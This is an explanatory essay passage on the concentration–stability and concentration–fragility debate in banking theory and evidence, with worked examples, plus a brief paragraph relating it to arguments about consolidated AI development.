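# Bank concentration and financial stability: the debate and what it offers reasoning about consolidated AI development

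## What concentration, competition and stability mean in banking

Economists have argued since the 1980s about whether a country is safer with a few large banks or with many smaller ones. Some hold that banks with little competition earn steady profits and have good reason not to risk losing them. Others say such banks charge their borrowers too much, rely on the state and do more damage when they fail. The answer matters to governments because they decide who may open a bank and which banks may merge, and because banking crises are expensive for them. *Competition and Financial Stability* (Allen and Gale 2003) reports estimates that put the average fiscal cost of dealing with failed banks at 16% of a country's annual output, though the average was 4.5% for banking crises without a currency crisis.

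### Why banks are fragile

Most savers want access to their money at short notice, while people who borrow to buy a house or build a factory need the money for years. A bank serves both groups by collecting deposits from many customers, who can withdraw them on demand, and using them to make long-term loans. Economists call this maturity transformation. It works because the customers do not all need their cash on the same day.

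Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig modelled it in 1983 and showed how it can break down. If enough depositors believe, even wrongly, that others are about to withdraw, each of them does best to withdraw first. The bank then has to call in loans early or sell assets for whatever they fetch, and the losses may ruin a bank that was sound a week before. The Nobel Prize organisation notes in *The laureates explained the central role of banks in financial crises* (2022) that the number of American banks halved in three years from 1930, with many failing because of runs. Ben Bernanke, who shared the Nobel prize in economics with Diamond and Dybvig, found that these failures made the Depression deeper and longer, partly because each failed bank's knowledge of its borrowers was lost.

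### Capital, and who bears the losses

A bank can also fail without a run if it loses too much money on its loans. How much it can lose depends on its equity capital, which is the money shareholders paid in plus the profits the bank has kept. Suppose a bank has made £100 of loans with £92 from depositors and £8 from shareholders. If £5 of the loans go bad, the remaining £95 still covers the depositors, and the shareholders' stake shrinks to £3. If £10 go bad, the bank has £90 to meet debts of £92 and is insolvent. Capital is a source of funding that the bank lends out, as it does deposits, but the bank has not promised to repay it. In *Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer, Farag, Harland and Nixon warn against picturing capital as cash that a bank sets aside.

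A bank can cover the loan losses it expects by charging interest. If it lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five to default, it can break even by charging a little over 5%. Capital has to absorb the losses that the bank did not expect, such as those in a deep recession, when many more borrowers default together.

Regulators impose capital requirements, which set how much of a bank's funding must be its owners' money. They usually measure this against risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe government bond. In 2026 the Bank of England reaffirmed a benchmark for Tier 1 capital (shareholders' equity and a few close substitutes) of around 13% of risk-weighted assets for the UK banking system as a whole.

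Banks left to themselves might choose less, because of two protections. Limited liability means that shareholders can lose only what they put in. Deposit insurance is a guarantee, normally from the state, that depositors will get their money back if the bank cannot pay. Diamond and Dybvig proposed it as a cure for runs, since insured depositors have no reason to rush to withdraw their money, and most countries now have a scheme. But insured depositors also have no reason to ask what the bank does with their money.

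The bank with £8 of capital can make safe loans that bring back £103 for certain, or risky loans that bring back either £120 or £70 with equal probability. The risky loans bring back less on average, £95, but the shareholders do better with them. Ignoring interest on deposits, safe loans leave the shareholders £11 after the bank repays its £92 of deposits. Risky loans leave them £28 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of £14, because the insurer covers the £22 shortfall when the loans bring back only £70. With £20 of capital and £80 of deposits, the shareholders get £23 from the safe loans and an average of £20 from the risky ones. The safe loans become the better choice for shareholders once capital exceeds £14.

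Economists call this kind of incentive moral hazard, and much of the debate about concentration is about what makes it better or worse. Deposit insurance is one source, but Allen and Gale point out that any firm funded by debt can tempt its owners in the same way, because the lenders bear the downside, and that the problem is acute in banks because deposits make up so much of their funding. Without insurance, depositors would have a motive to monitor their bank, but Carletti and Hartmann (2002), in *Competition and Stability*, describe them as mostly small and relatively uninformed, which makes them poor at it.

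### The two views and their names

On the concentration–stability view, a system of fewer banks with more market power is safer. *Bank Concentration and Fragility* (Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine, 2007) gives four reasons. Higher profits cushion a bank against losses. They also raise its franchise value, the future profits it would lose by failing, which makes gambling less attractive. Supervisors may find a few banks easier to watch than many, and large banks may spread their loans over more regions and industries. Corbae and Levine, in *Competition, Stability and Efficiency in Financial Markets*, similarly argue that competition makes banks more efficient but reduces their profits, leaving bankers with less to lose.

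The concentration–fragility view holds that a banking system with fewer, larger banks is more dangerous. One argument is that banks with little competition charge higher loan rates, which gives borrowing firms a reason to choose riskier projects, and more of those projects fail. Proponents also doubt that large banks are easier to supervise, since size tends to bring complexity. And they argue that an implicit guarantee encourages the largest banks to take more risk, because the state is expected to rescue them even though no law requires it to.

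Each view has a second name, based on the effect of competition instead of concentration. In *Bank competition and financial stability*, Berger, Klapper and Turk-Ariss (2017) call the concentration–stability view "competition–fragility" and the concentration–fragility view "competition–stability", so the two names ending in "stability" refer to opposite views. They also observe that the two views need not contradict each other. A bank might have riskier borrowers because it charges them more, and still be less likely to fail if it has enough extra capital.

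Early surveys of the theory already cast doubt on a simple rule linking competition and stability. Carletti and Hartmann concluded that the supposed trade-off between them does not hold in general and that the effects depend heavily on the case. Allen and Gale worked through a range of models and got different answers.

People who work on AI governance are interested in the dispute because some arguments for consolidated AI development, in which one project or very few developers build the most capable systems, resemble the concentration–stability view. On this reasoning, a developer without close rivals has more room to be cautious and is easier for a regulator to watch. Critics can draw on the fragility view, in which large firms are hard to supervise and too important for the state to let fail.

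### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the share of a banking market held by its few largest banks. The simplest measure is the concentration ratio, usually the share of all bank assets held by the largest three or five. Beck and colleagues, using data from 1980 to 1997, report concentration of 24% in Japan, 58% in Canada and 100% in Benin.

A concentration ratio leaves out every bank below the cut-off and does not show how the leaders divide their share. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI, is the sum of the squares of every bank's percentage share of the market. Shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A single bank with the whole market scores 10,000, and a market of very many tiny banks scores close to zero. Shares of 30, 30, 30 and 10 give the same three-bank ratio as the first market, 90%, but an HHI of 2,800, because the leaders are more equal.

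The index is useful for judging mergers. If the banks with 20% and 10% merge, the HHI rises by twice the product of their shares, or 400 points, to 3,400. In *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, the U.S. Department of Justice classifies a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated and presumes that a merger that adds more than 100 points in such a market is likely to increase market power.

Any such figure depends on how one defines the market. A country with hundreds of banks may have a very low HHI even if one of its towns has only two. When Carletti and Hartmann wrote, they thought that banking was fragmented in most countries and that high concentration was possible mainly at the local level.

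### Measuring competition

Competition is how much actual or potential rivals hold down a bank's margins. It differs from concentration because it includes potential rivals. The World Bank, in *Banking competition*, explains that in a contestable market, which new banks can easily enter and unprofitable banks can easily leave, the threat of entry forces even a handful of banks to behave competitively. Beck and colleagues add the reverse case, a country with many banks that each have a local monopoly. They also note that a merger can result from competition. Bikker, Shaffer and Spierdijk, in *Assessing Competition with the Panzar-Rosse Model*, cite studies in which banks behaved much more competitively than the market structure suggested and others in which they behaved much less competitively.

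Researchers have therefore tried to measure behaviour directly. The Lerner index, which dates from a 1934 article by the economist Abba Lerner, is the gap between a firm's price and its marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit), as a fraction of the price. For a bank, the price is its revenue per pound of assets. If that is 8 pence and the marginal cost is 6 pence, the index is (8 − 6) / 8 = 0.25. Under perfect competition, price equals marginal cost and the index is zero. FRED's *Lerner Index in Banking Market for World*, a series of World Bank data, was 0.185 for 1996 and 0.27 for 2009. Shaffer and Spierdijk (2019) quote a description of the index as economists' standard measure of market power. Its weakness is that researchers cannot observe a bank's marginal cost and have to estimate it from a statistical model of the bank's total costs.

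The Panzar–Rosse H-statistic uses the link between a bank's input prices and its revenue, so it doesn't require an estimate of marginal cost. A researcher estimates the percentage change in revenue when the price of each input (deposits, staff, and premises and equipment) rises by 1%, then adds up the results. Estimates of 0.5, 0.15 and 0.05 give an H of 0.7. In a perfectly competitive market H equals 1, because price already equals cost, so a 10% rise in all input prices has to raise revenue by 10%. A monopolist has an H of zero or less, because when its costs rise it raises its price, customers borrow less, and its revenue falls.

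Intermediate values of H are not a safe measure of the degree of competition, although many studies have used them as one. Shaffer and Spierdijk (2015), in *The Panzar–Rosse revenue test and market power in banking*, proved that H can be positive when banks have substantial market power. Shaffer and Spierdijk (2017), in an empirical chapter with the same main title, examined an American market with only two banks and found "competitive" values of H alongside non-competitive outcomes. A study that ranks countries by H may therefore be ranking them by something other than competition.

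A newer measure, the Boone indicator, is the percentage change in a bank's profits when its marginal cost rises by 1%. The more negative it is, the more profit banks lose by being inefficient. These measures do not always move together. Igan, Martinez Peria and colleagues (2021), in *When They Go Low, We Go High?*, found that the Lerner index showed a marked rise in bank market power in advanced economies, especially after the global financial crisis, while other common indicators moved much less. Two careful studies of competition and stability can therefore reach different results just because they use different measures.

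### Measuring the safety of a bank and of a system

The usual measure of a single bank's safety is the Z-score, which is the bank's average return on assets plus its equity-to-assets ratio, divided by the standard deviation of its return on assets. A bank with an average return of 1%, equity of 9% of assets and a standard deviation of 1% has a Z-score of (1 + 9) / 1 = 10. The bank becomes insolvent if it loses more than its equity, which here means a return below −9%. That is ten percentage points, or ten standard deviations, below its average.

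How safe a score of 10 is depends on the distribution of returns. If returns followed a bell curve, a loss large enough to wipe out the bank's equity would practically never happen. With no assumption about the distribution, Chebyshev's inequality shows only that the probability is at most about 1% in each period. Mercadier and Strobel derive tighter bounds for distributions with a single peak, and warn against confusing this measure with the Altman Z-score of corporate finance.

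Banks can have the same Z-score for different reasons. A bank with returns of 3%, equity of 12% and a standard deviation of 1.5% also scores 10, although its returns vary more. This matters to the dispute because market power might raise both a bank's profits and the riskiness of its loans, and the score captures only the net result. The score has two further limits, according to the World Bank's *Financial stability*. It relies on accounting data, which banks may be able to smooth, and it assesses each bank separately.

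If ten banks each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year and their failures are unrelated, the chance that all ten fail together is one in a hundred billion billion. If all ten have lent to the same property developers, it may be close to 1%. Their Z-scores could be the same in both cases. Carletti and Hartmann distinguish two ways that banks can fail together. One bank's trouble can spread to others through loans between banks and through depositors' fears, or a shock to the whole economy can hit many banks at once.

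There is no single definition of a systemic crisis. Beck and colleagues count one if the authorities take emergency measures such as deposit freezes or blanket guarantees, if they nationalise banks on a large scale, if bad loans reach 10% of the banking system's assets, or if the rescue costs at least 2% of GDP. By this definition, the 69 countries they studied had 47 crises. In a large country, small banks can fail every year without meeting any of these conditions, while the failure of one very large bank might meet several. So evidence that large banks fail less often doesn't show that a system of large banks has fewer crises.

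The most stable banking system is not necessarily the best one. In some of Allen and Gale's models, efficiency requires that banks sometimes fail, though those models omit costs such as unemployment. Allen and Gale also note that weak competition imposes costs continuously, while a financial crisis may occur only once a decade or less.

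## The franchise-value argument for limiting competition, 1933–2000

For about forty years after the Depression, the United States limited competition between banks to keep them safe. Congress created federal deposit insurance in 1933, along with rules that protected banks' profits. Banks could not pay interest on checking accounts, and the Federal Reserve's Regulation Q capped the rates they paid on savings. Officials rationed charters, the licences new banks needed, and state and federal laws confined most banks to a small area. Thrifts, which took savings deposits and specialised in home mortgages, had their own insurer from 1934, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation.

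Matutes and Vives (2000), in *Imperfect competition, risk taking, and regulation in banking*, credit the regulation of this period with a stable banking system from the 1940s to the 1970s. Insuring deposits was also cheap. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) had expenses of about $50 million to $200 million a year in the 1970s, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Regulating Bank Capital* (1987).

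Inflation undermined the caps. After the oil shock of 1973, prices rose faster than the highest rate a bank could pay, so savers lost purchasing power by leaving money on deposit. Many moved it to money-market mutual funds, which the caps did not cover. At congressional hearings in 1979, supporters of deregulation cited studies of 1920s banks that had found no relation between the rate a bank paid and its risk, a finding that Rolnick disputed in 1987. A 1980 act began to phase out the caps, and by 1983 all deposit-taking institutions could compete freely on rates. Many states were also loosening their limits on branches.

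Then banks and thrifts began to fail in large numbers. By March 1989 the thrift insurer was insolvent by about $90 billion, according to a Treasury estimate in the San Francisco Fed's *The Thrift Insurance Crisis* (1989). Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, cite an estimate that the thrift crisis caused losses of $180 billion, or 3.2% of GDP.

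Deposit insurance had given bankers a reason to take excessive risks since 1933, so it could not by itself explain why bank failures rose in the 1980s. According to the franchise-value argument, profits protected from competition had given bankers a stronger reason to be careful, which they lost when competition increased.

### What shareholders lose when a bank fails

Marcus (1984), in *Deregulation and bank financial policy*, pointed out that the standard account of moral hazard left out the charter and its franchise value, both of which a bank loses if it becomes insolvent.

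In the earlier example, shareholders preferred risky loans, which left them with either £28 or nothing, to safe loans, which left them with £11. Now suppose the charter is worth another £10 to them. Safe loans leave them with £21. Risky loans leave them with £38 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of £19, so they prefer the safe loans. They would do so whenever the charter was worth more than £6.

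Park and Peristiani, in *Are Bank Shareholders Enemies of Regulators*, give a general version of this trade-off. If the bank fails, the insurer covers the shortfall between its debts and its assets, but the shareholders lose the charter. Their gain from risk is therefore

chance of failure × (shortfall − charter value).

In the example this is 0.5 × (£22 − £10) = £6. The risky loans return £8 less on average than the safe ones, so the gain is too small to make them worthwhile.

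Marcus found that the threat of losing its charter can make a bank either extremely cautious or extremely risk-seeking. Judging by the formula, this is because shareholders' wealth first falls and then rises as the bank takes more risk, so they do best at one extreme or the other. If a bank that takes only a little risk fails, its shortfall will be small, so its shareholders lose the whole charter and escape only a small debt. If the bank takes much more risk, the shortfall can grow larger than the charter value. Charter values could therefore decline for years with little effect on a bank's behaviour, until the bank switches from caution to gambling.

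### Keeley's test

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, asked whether this could explain the 1980s. He hypothesized that increased competition reduced charter values, and that banks with less valuable charters then held less capital and chose riskier assets. In the 1988 working paper of the same title, he tested this on 85 large bank holding companies (companies that own banks) from 1970 to 1986.

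A charter's value does not appear in a bank's accounts, so Keeley inferred it from share prices, using a ratio called q. The ratio is the market value of a company's shares plus the book value of its debts, divided by the book value of its assets. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets and $94 of debts, so its shareholders' stake has a book value of $6. If its shares sell for $9 in total, q is (9 + 94) / 100 = 1.03. Investors are paying $3 more than book value, and Keeley took this premium as a sign of market power.

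Keeley found that banks with a higher q held more capital relative to their assets and paid lower interest on large certificates of deposit. These fixed-term deposits are too big for the insurance to cover in full, so their holders demand a higher rate from a bank they think might fail. Banks with more market power therefore had more capital to absorb losses, and large depositors considered them less likely to fail. According to Hellmann and colleagues, Keeley's paper links reforms that increased competition to falling franchise values, and those falling values to the bank failures of the 1980s.

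Keeley's result is good evidence that banks with high market values were safer, but weaker evidence that protection from competition made them safer. If a bank makes bad loans, its share price falls, which lowers q and its capital at market prices and raises the rate it pays on large deposits. The three would therefore move together even if market power had no effect on risk. Good management can also raise q. Gambling can too, in principle, because shares are worth more when the insurer bears part of the losses. But this can't explain Keeley's result, since it would make risky banks look valuable and he found the opposite.

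His sample of large companies with traded shares also left out the institutions with the worst record, which were thrifts and the small banks that made up most bank failures in the 1980s. He did not test whether concentration makes banks safer. A bank can have a high q even in a market with many competitors.

### Other explanations of the thrift crisis

The thrifts' troubles had a cause that had little to do with competition. The San Francisco Fed identifies the large, unexpected rise in interest rates from late 1979 through 1981 as the catalyst. Thrifts held long-term, fixed-rate mortgages and funded them with short-term deposits. A thrift that earned 7% on its old mortgages and had to pay 11% for deposits lost $4 a year on every $100. Accounting rules let it keep recording the mortgages at face value, so it could look solvent when it was not. Hundreds of insolvent thrifts were still open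 in the mid-1980s.

The owners of such a thrift had no capital or franchise value left to protect, so the franchise-value argument predicts that they would gamble, and in that respect the crisis fits it. But the interest-rate shock had destroyed much of the franchise value before deposit rates were fully deregulated, and would have done so even without new competitors. The rate caps might have reduced the losses by holding down what thrifts paid for deposits, but savers were already leaving for mutual funds.

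The Minneapolis Fed's *A case for reforming federal deposit insurance* makes a different criticism, that Congress and regulators relaxed the rules on banks without reforming deposit insurance, so banks became more competitive but took considerably more risk. Keeley's abstract is compatible with this, arguing that fixed-price insurance is not viable without regulation. The two accounts differ mainly in the remedy. If competition is dangerous because the insurer charges safe and risky banks the same, the government can either limit competition or change what the insurer charges.

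### Later tests of charter value

Several later studies found the relationship Keeley described, but only in some banks or some periods. Brewer and Mondschean (1994) compared thrifts with high and low capital and found that, among those with low capital, the ones holding more junk bonds (high-yield debt from risky companies) had better stock returns. This suggests that investors approved of the risk when there was little to lose. Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996) found that banks with higher franchise values had lower risk by several stock market measures and tended to hold more capital.

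Park and Peristiani tried to find the level of risk at which shareholders stop wanting caution. They used records of actual failures to estimate each holding company's probability of failing within a year, then examined how q varied with that probability between 1986 and 1992. Up to a probability of about 17%, companies with more risk had a lower q, so the danger to the charter outweighed the benefit of passing losses to the insurer. The relationship reversed above 17%, but only about 3% of the companies were in that range. The threshold was higher for banks with many loyal depositors, as the theory predicts for banks with more valuable charters.

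This was a period of serious banking trouble, so the 3% figure significantly qualifies the claim that low charter values had turned banks into gamblers. At most holding companies, shareholders' interests were still aligned with the regulator's, and Park and Peristiani conclude that shareholders were mostly a check on incompetent and self-serving managers. But a few institutions can still cost an insurer a great deal, and the estimate covers holding companies, not the insolvent thrifts, where the incentive to gamble was probably strongest.

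Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, repeated the exercise for 1986 to 2003. Charter value restrained risk strongly in the earlier years, when charters were worth little on average, but the effect weakened later even though average charter values had risen substantially. They think this is probably because banks held much more capital from the early 1990s and supervisors and bond investors had become better at penalising risk. If so, franchise value matters most when other safeguards are poor. They also found that size and operating efficiency were two main drivers of charter value, so it is harder to attribute a high q to weak competition.

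Some newer evidence does not depend on share prices. *Bank Risk Taking* measures banks' power in the deposit market and finds that banks with more of it take less credit risk. An increase of one standard deviation in deposit market power is associated with a 7.2% lower ratio of risk-weighted assets to Tier 1 capital. This supports the franchise-value argument as it applies to deposits, but the study compares banks with one another, not whole banking systems.

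### When a bank stays prudent

Hellmann and colleagues modelled the argument with a bank that chooses each year between safety and gambling. They wrote after the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and during Japan's long banking crisis, and suspected that financial liberalisation had helped cause both. Governments had let in new banks and lifted limits on deposit rates and property lending, usually without raising capital requirements or strengthening supervision.

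In the model, a bank takes insured deposits at an interest rate r and invests them in one of two ways. A prudent investment returns α for certain. A gamble returns γ, which is more than α, with probability θ, and otherwise loses so much that the bank cannot repay its depositors. On average the gamble returns less, but if it fails, the insurer bears the loss. The regulator cannot see which investment the bank chose, but it closes any insolvent bank at the end of each year.

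Consider first a bank with no capital. For each pound of deposits, prudence earns α − r every year. Gambling earns θ(γ − r) on average this year, because the bank keeps the margin only if it succeeds. The bank values a pound of next year's profit at δ pounds today, where δ is a number below 1 called the discount factor. If it is always prudent, its profits are worth

V = (α − r) / (1 − δ).

This total includes the current year's profit. A bank that fails at the end of the year loses everything from next year onwards, which is worth δV, and its chance of failing if it gambles is 1 − θ. It stays prudent if

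θ(γ − r) − (α − r) ≤ (1 − θ) × δV.

The left-hand side is the one-year gain from gambling and the right-hand side is the expected loss of future profits. Substituting for V and solving for r gives the highest deposit rate at which the bank is prudent:

r ≤ [α(1 − δθ) − θγ(1 − δ)] / (1 − θ).

Suppose the safe return is 8%, the gamble pays 10% with probability 0.9, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the gamble fails, the bank loses 30% of the money and its shareholders get nothing. The gamble returns 6% on average. The formula gives a maximum deposit rate of (0.08 × 0.19 − 0.9 × 0.10 × 0.1) / 0.1 = 0.062, or 6.2%. The table compares this rate with a lower and a higher one, per £100 of deposits.

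| Deposit rate | Yearly profit if prudent | Average profit from one year's gamble | Gain from gambling | Value of future profits | Expected loss of future profits | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | £5.00 | £6.30 | £1.30 | £45.00 | £4.50 | Prudent |
| 6.2% | £1.80 | £3.42 | £1.62 | £16.20 | £1.62 | Indifferent |
| 7% | £1.00 | £2.70 | £1.70 | £9.00 | £0.90 | Gambles |

The gain from gambling hardly changes between the rows. Competition matters because it raises the deposit rate, which reduces the future profits the bank would lose if the gamble failed.

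The strength of competition determines which row a bank is in. If a bank intends to be prudent and holds no capital, its most profitable deposit rate is α × ε / (ε + 1), where α is the safe return and ε is the percentage increase in its deposits when it raises its rate by 1% and its rivals do not follow. With a safe return of 8%, the bank pays 3% if ε is 0.6 and 7% if ε is 7. It crosses the 6.2% threshold when ε is about 3.4. As ε grows without limit, the deposit rate approaches 8% and franchise value disappears.

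The result also depends on how much weight the bank gives to future profits. With a discount factor close to 1, almost any steady profit is enough to keep it prudent. A manager who expects to leave next year might act as if the discount factor were much lower. The threat of closure also stops working if the regulator lets insolvent banks stay open, as the American authorities did with many thrifts.

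### Capital requirements and deposit-rate ceilings

Hellmann and colleagues agree that making shareholders put more of their own money at risk can reduce gambling, but they show that it has two opposing effects. Shareholders lose that money if the gamble fails, which discourages gambling. But if they require a higher return than safe loans earn, holding capital reduces the bank's yearly profit and therefore its franchise value, which encourages gambling.

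Suppose the bank that pays 7% on deposits has to hold £12 of capital for every £100 of deposits, and shareholders require a 10% return on that capital. The bank now invests £112. If it is prudent, it gets back £120.96 and pays its depositors £107. Shareholders need £13.20 to recover their capital and required return, which leaves £0.76. A successful gamble brings in £123.20, or £16.20 after paying depositors. Allowing for the 10% chance of failure, that averages £14.58, which leaves £1.38 after the £13.20. The gain from gambling has therefore fallen from £1.70 to £0.62. The value of future profits has also fallen, from £9.00 to £6.84, so a 10% chance of losing them is an expected loss of £0.68. That is slightly more than the gain from gambling, so the bank is now prudent.

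A higher capital requirement makes gambling more attractive when the harm to franchise value exceeds the benefit of having capital at risk. With the numbers used here and no change in the cost of capital, this happens only if the discount factor is above about 0.98. A bank that values future profits this highly would be prudent without any capital at deposit rates up to about 7.6%, so the perverse effect arises mainly in banks that need little restraint. Hellmann and colleagues add, however, that when every bank faces the requirement, they all seek equity at once, which raises the return shareholders demand and strengthens the effect.

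To prevent gambling, the regulator has to demand more capital when banks compete for deposits than it would if each bank's deposits were fixed. With £12 of capital, the bank earns £0.76 on each £100 of deposits if it is prudent, but £1.38 on average if it gambles. A bank that plans to gamble therefore gains more from each new depositor, and it can attract depositors from its rivals by paying more than 7%.

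A ceiling on deposit rates blocks this strategy. The regulator could set the ceiling at the rate banks already pay and then reduce the capital requirement. Depositors would receive the same interest, banks would save on capital, and no bank would have a reason to gamble. Hellmann and colleagues prove that, in their basic model, some combination of this kind always makes banks better off than a capital requirement alone, without making depositors or the insurer worse off. They drop the strict version of this claim when they allow for effects on the rest of the economy, because less capital could reduce lending and harm borrowers.

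They also argue that the ceiling can be useful even if it is above the rate that prudent banks choose to pay. It would then leave ordinary competition alone and stop only banks trying to grow quickly by overbidding for deposits. They suggest setting it at a fixed margin above the yield on Treasury bills of similar maturity, so that it rises with inflation, unlike the ceilings under Regulation Q.

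### Objections to protecting bank profits

The American experience raises several objections to ceilings on deposit rates, and Hellmann and colleagues accept some of them. Banks that could not compete on interest competed by giving away toasters, opening extra branches and advertising, which used up part of the profit that was supposed to keep them careful. A ceiling that is too low drives savers to other products, as it did in the 1970s, and one that is too high has no effect. When a ceiling holds rates down, it moves money from savers to banks. A saver with £100 who earns 3% instead of 7% loses £4 a year.

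The case against relying on capital also assumes that capital is expensive. If shareholders required only the 8% that safe loans earn, the bank paying 7% on deposits would need about £9 of capital for every £100 of deposits, and its franchise value would not fall. Hellmann and colleagues reply that if capital were costless, regulators would already demand enough of it and banks would gladly comply. But insured deposits are cheap partly because the insurer bears some of the risk, so replacing them with capital can be costly for a bank even if it is not costly for the country, and the bank may resist for that reason.

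The argument also concerns profits and deposit rates, so it is narrower than an argument for having few banks. Hellmann and colleagues note that limiting entry would raise franchise value, much as weaker competition between existing banks does. But they regard it as less effective than a deposit-rate ceiling because existing banks could still bid for each other's depositors. They also mention limits on how fast a bank can grow, restrictions on risky assets, and insurance premiums that depend on risk.

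Matutes and Vives show how much the franchise-value argument depends on banks caring about future profits. In their model, two banks with no capital compete for deposits only once. If depositors cannot see how a bank invests, both banks choose the riskiest assets available, however much market power they have, because neither has future profits to protect. Market power makes failure less likely in the model only because banks promise depositors less.

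In this model, the two banks compete more intensely the more similar savers consider them. If loans return 8% on average and savers can earn 3% elsewhere, banks that do not compete at all keep an expected margin of 2.5 percentage points, and banks that savers regard as identical keep none. Whether competition pushes deposit rates too high depends on how much a bank's failure harms people outside it, for instance by disrupting payments or undermining confidence in other banks. If that harm is large and competition is intense, rates are too high and a ceiling on them can help. If the banks have a great deal of market power, rates may be too low, and a ceiling would only make savers worse off.

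When all banks pay the same premium for deposit insurance, depositors ignore risk and respond more strongly to interest rates, so competing banks tend to offer higher ones. Rates are then too high even if failure costs outsiders nothing, and Matutes and Vives conclude that the government needs limits on assets as well as on deposits. Premiums based on risk produce lower deposit rates and fewer failures than a market with no insurance, though rates may still be too high. To set the right ceiling on deposit rates, a regulator would have to know how closely the banks compete, how risky their investments are and what a failure would cost.

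Both models focus on competition for deposits and leave out the effect of loan interest rates on how much risk borrowers take. But a bank with market power over local savers often has it over local firms too, and a firm that pays a higher interest rate may choose a riskier project.

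## How high loan rates can make concentrated banks riskier, 2000–2010

The franchise-value argument predicts that competition makes banks riskier. In the 2000s, economists showed that competition can instead make banks safer because of how borrowers choose their projects. They then showed that this result depends on how strongly loan defaults are correlated.

### When the bank chooses the risk

Allen and Gale modeled n identical banks competing for government-insured deposits, with a regulator deciding how many banks to license. Each bank chooses how much to collect and sets a target return, y, for its investments. These pay y with probability p(y) and nothing otherwise, and p(y) falls as y rises. All of a bank's investments succeed or fail together. The more deposits the banks seek in total, the higher the deposit rate R they have to pay.

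A successful bank keeps y − R on each pound, and a failed one keeps nothing. When every bank is doing the best it can given what the others do,

p(y) / −p′(y) = y − R = R′ × d.

Here d is one bank's deposits, R′ is how fast the deposit rate rises as banks collect more, and −p′(y) is how fast the chance of success falls as the target rises.

The right-hand equality determines the bank's margin. A bank with many deposits is reluctant to seek more, because that would raise the rate it pays on all of them. When there are many banks, each has few deposits and almost no reason to hold back, so the margin shrinks towards zero. The left-hand equality determines how much risk the bank takes. A bank with a thin margin loses little by failing, so it aims for a high return that it will probably miss. As the number of banks grows without limit, they choose the riskiest investments available.

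Suppose a target return y, measured as a fraction of the highest possible target, succeeds with probability p(y) = 1 − y, and the deposit rate rises in proportion to total deposits. With n banks, the chance of success is 1 / (n + 2), which is one in three for a single bank and one in ten for eight. A target that succeeds half the time gives the highest average return, so even a single bank takes too much risk.

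Charging every bank the same premium for deposit insurance does not solve the problem. Allen and Gale find that a regulator who wants the largest total gain from banking should never let the number of banks grow without limit, and may want to keep it quite small. They call the model highly stylised.

### When the borrower chooses the risk

Suppose a firm borrows £100 for one of two projects. The safe project brings in £120 for certain. The risky one brings in £130 half the time and nothing the other half. At a loan rate of 5%, the firm keeps £15 from the safe project and an average of £12.50 from the risky one, so it chooses the safe one. At 15%, it keeps £5 from the safe project and an average of £7.50 from the risky one, so it chooses the risky one.

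Higher loan rates lead borrowers to choose riskier projects, which is known as the risk-shifting effect. The owners of a borrowing firm face the same moral hazard as a bank's shareholders because they also have limited liability. The more of the safe return the bank takes, the less the owners lose if the firm fails. Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss made the idea well known in a 1981 paper on why banks ration credit.

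*The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd and de Nicoló, 2005) added the loan market to the theory of bank competition. In its model, banks compete for insured deposits and lend the money to firms, and each firm chooses its project's target return and therefore its risk. When more banks enter, they bid the deposit rate up and the loan rate down, which shrinks each bank's margin. Because the firms choose the risk, a bank cannot respond by taking more of it. The firms pay less interest, so they choose safer projects. All the loans succeed or fail together, so each bank is exactly as safe as its borrowers.

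The table extends the earlier illustration to this case. It assumes that firms borrow more only if the loan rate falls, and that the loan rate falls from 1 as fast as the deposit rate rises.

| Number of banks | Deposit rate if banks choose the risk | Chance of success | Loan rate if firms choose the risk | Deposit rate | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 33% | 0.67 | 0.33 | 17% |
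| 2 | 0.50 | 25% | 0.63 | 0.38 | 19% |
| 8 | 0.80 | 10% | 0.55 | 0.45 | 23% |
| Very many | 1.00 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25% |

The chances of success are far too low to be realistic for actual banks, so only whether they rise or fall matters. As more banks enter, the chances fall if banks choose the risk and rise if firms choose it.

De Nicolo and Boyd presented an earlier version of the argument in *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited* (2003). They argued that the older theory had made regulators and central bankers less favourable to competition and had encouraged mergers as a response to banking instability. If borrowers' behaviour matters most, those mergers could have made loans riskier.

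Real banks hold both bonds and loans. *Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd, De Nicolò and Al Jalal, 2006) distinguishes a portfolio problem, in which a bank buys an asset such as a government bond and takes its returns as given, from a contracting problem, in which the borrower's actions depend on the loan's terms. The paper adds safe bonds to a model of each problem. A bank with enough bonds can repay its depositors even if all its loans fail, so it cannot pass losses to the deposit insurer and has no reason to take excessive risk.

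The two models still give opposite predictions about competition and bank failure when each bank responds to what the others do. But if banks settle on the outcome most profitable for all of them, the deposit-market model also predicts less risk with more competition. Both models can also predict that banks in concentrated markets put a larger share of their money into bonds, which could make them safer but would mean they finance fewer firms.

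### Loans that do not all default together

In Boyd and de Nicoló's model, the amount of interest a bank collects doesn't affect its safety, because either every loan is repaid and the bank is solvent anyway, or every loan defaults and there is no interest to collect. At a real bank, only some loans default, so a higher loan rate brings in more interest from the others to cover the losses. This is called the margin effect.

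Martinez-Miera and Repullo added this effect to the model in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?*, a 2008 working paper published in a journal in 2010. Firms choose their own probability of default, p, which rises with the loan rate r. Banks have no capital and fund their loans entirely with insured deposits, on which they pay no interest. More banks means more lending and a lower loan rate.

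To let defaults be partly related, they used a formula by Oldrich Vasicek that also underlies the international bank capital rules known as Basel II. A firm's project fails if

−Φ⁻¹(p) + √ρ × z + √(1 − ρ) × ε < 0.

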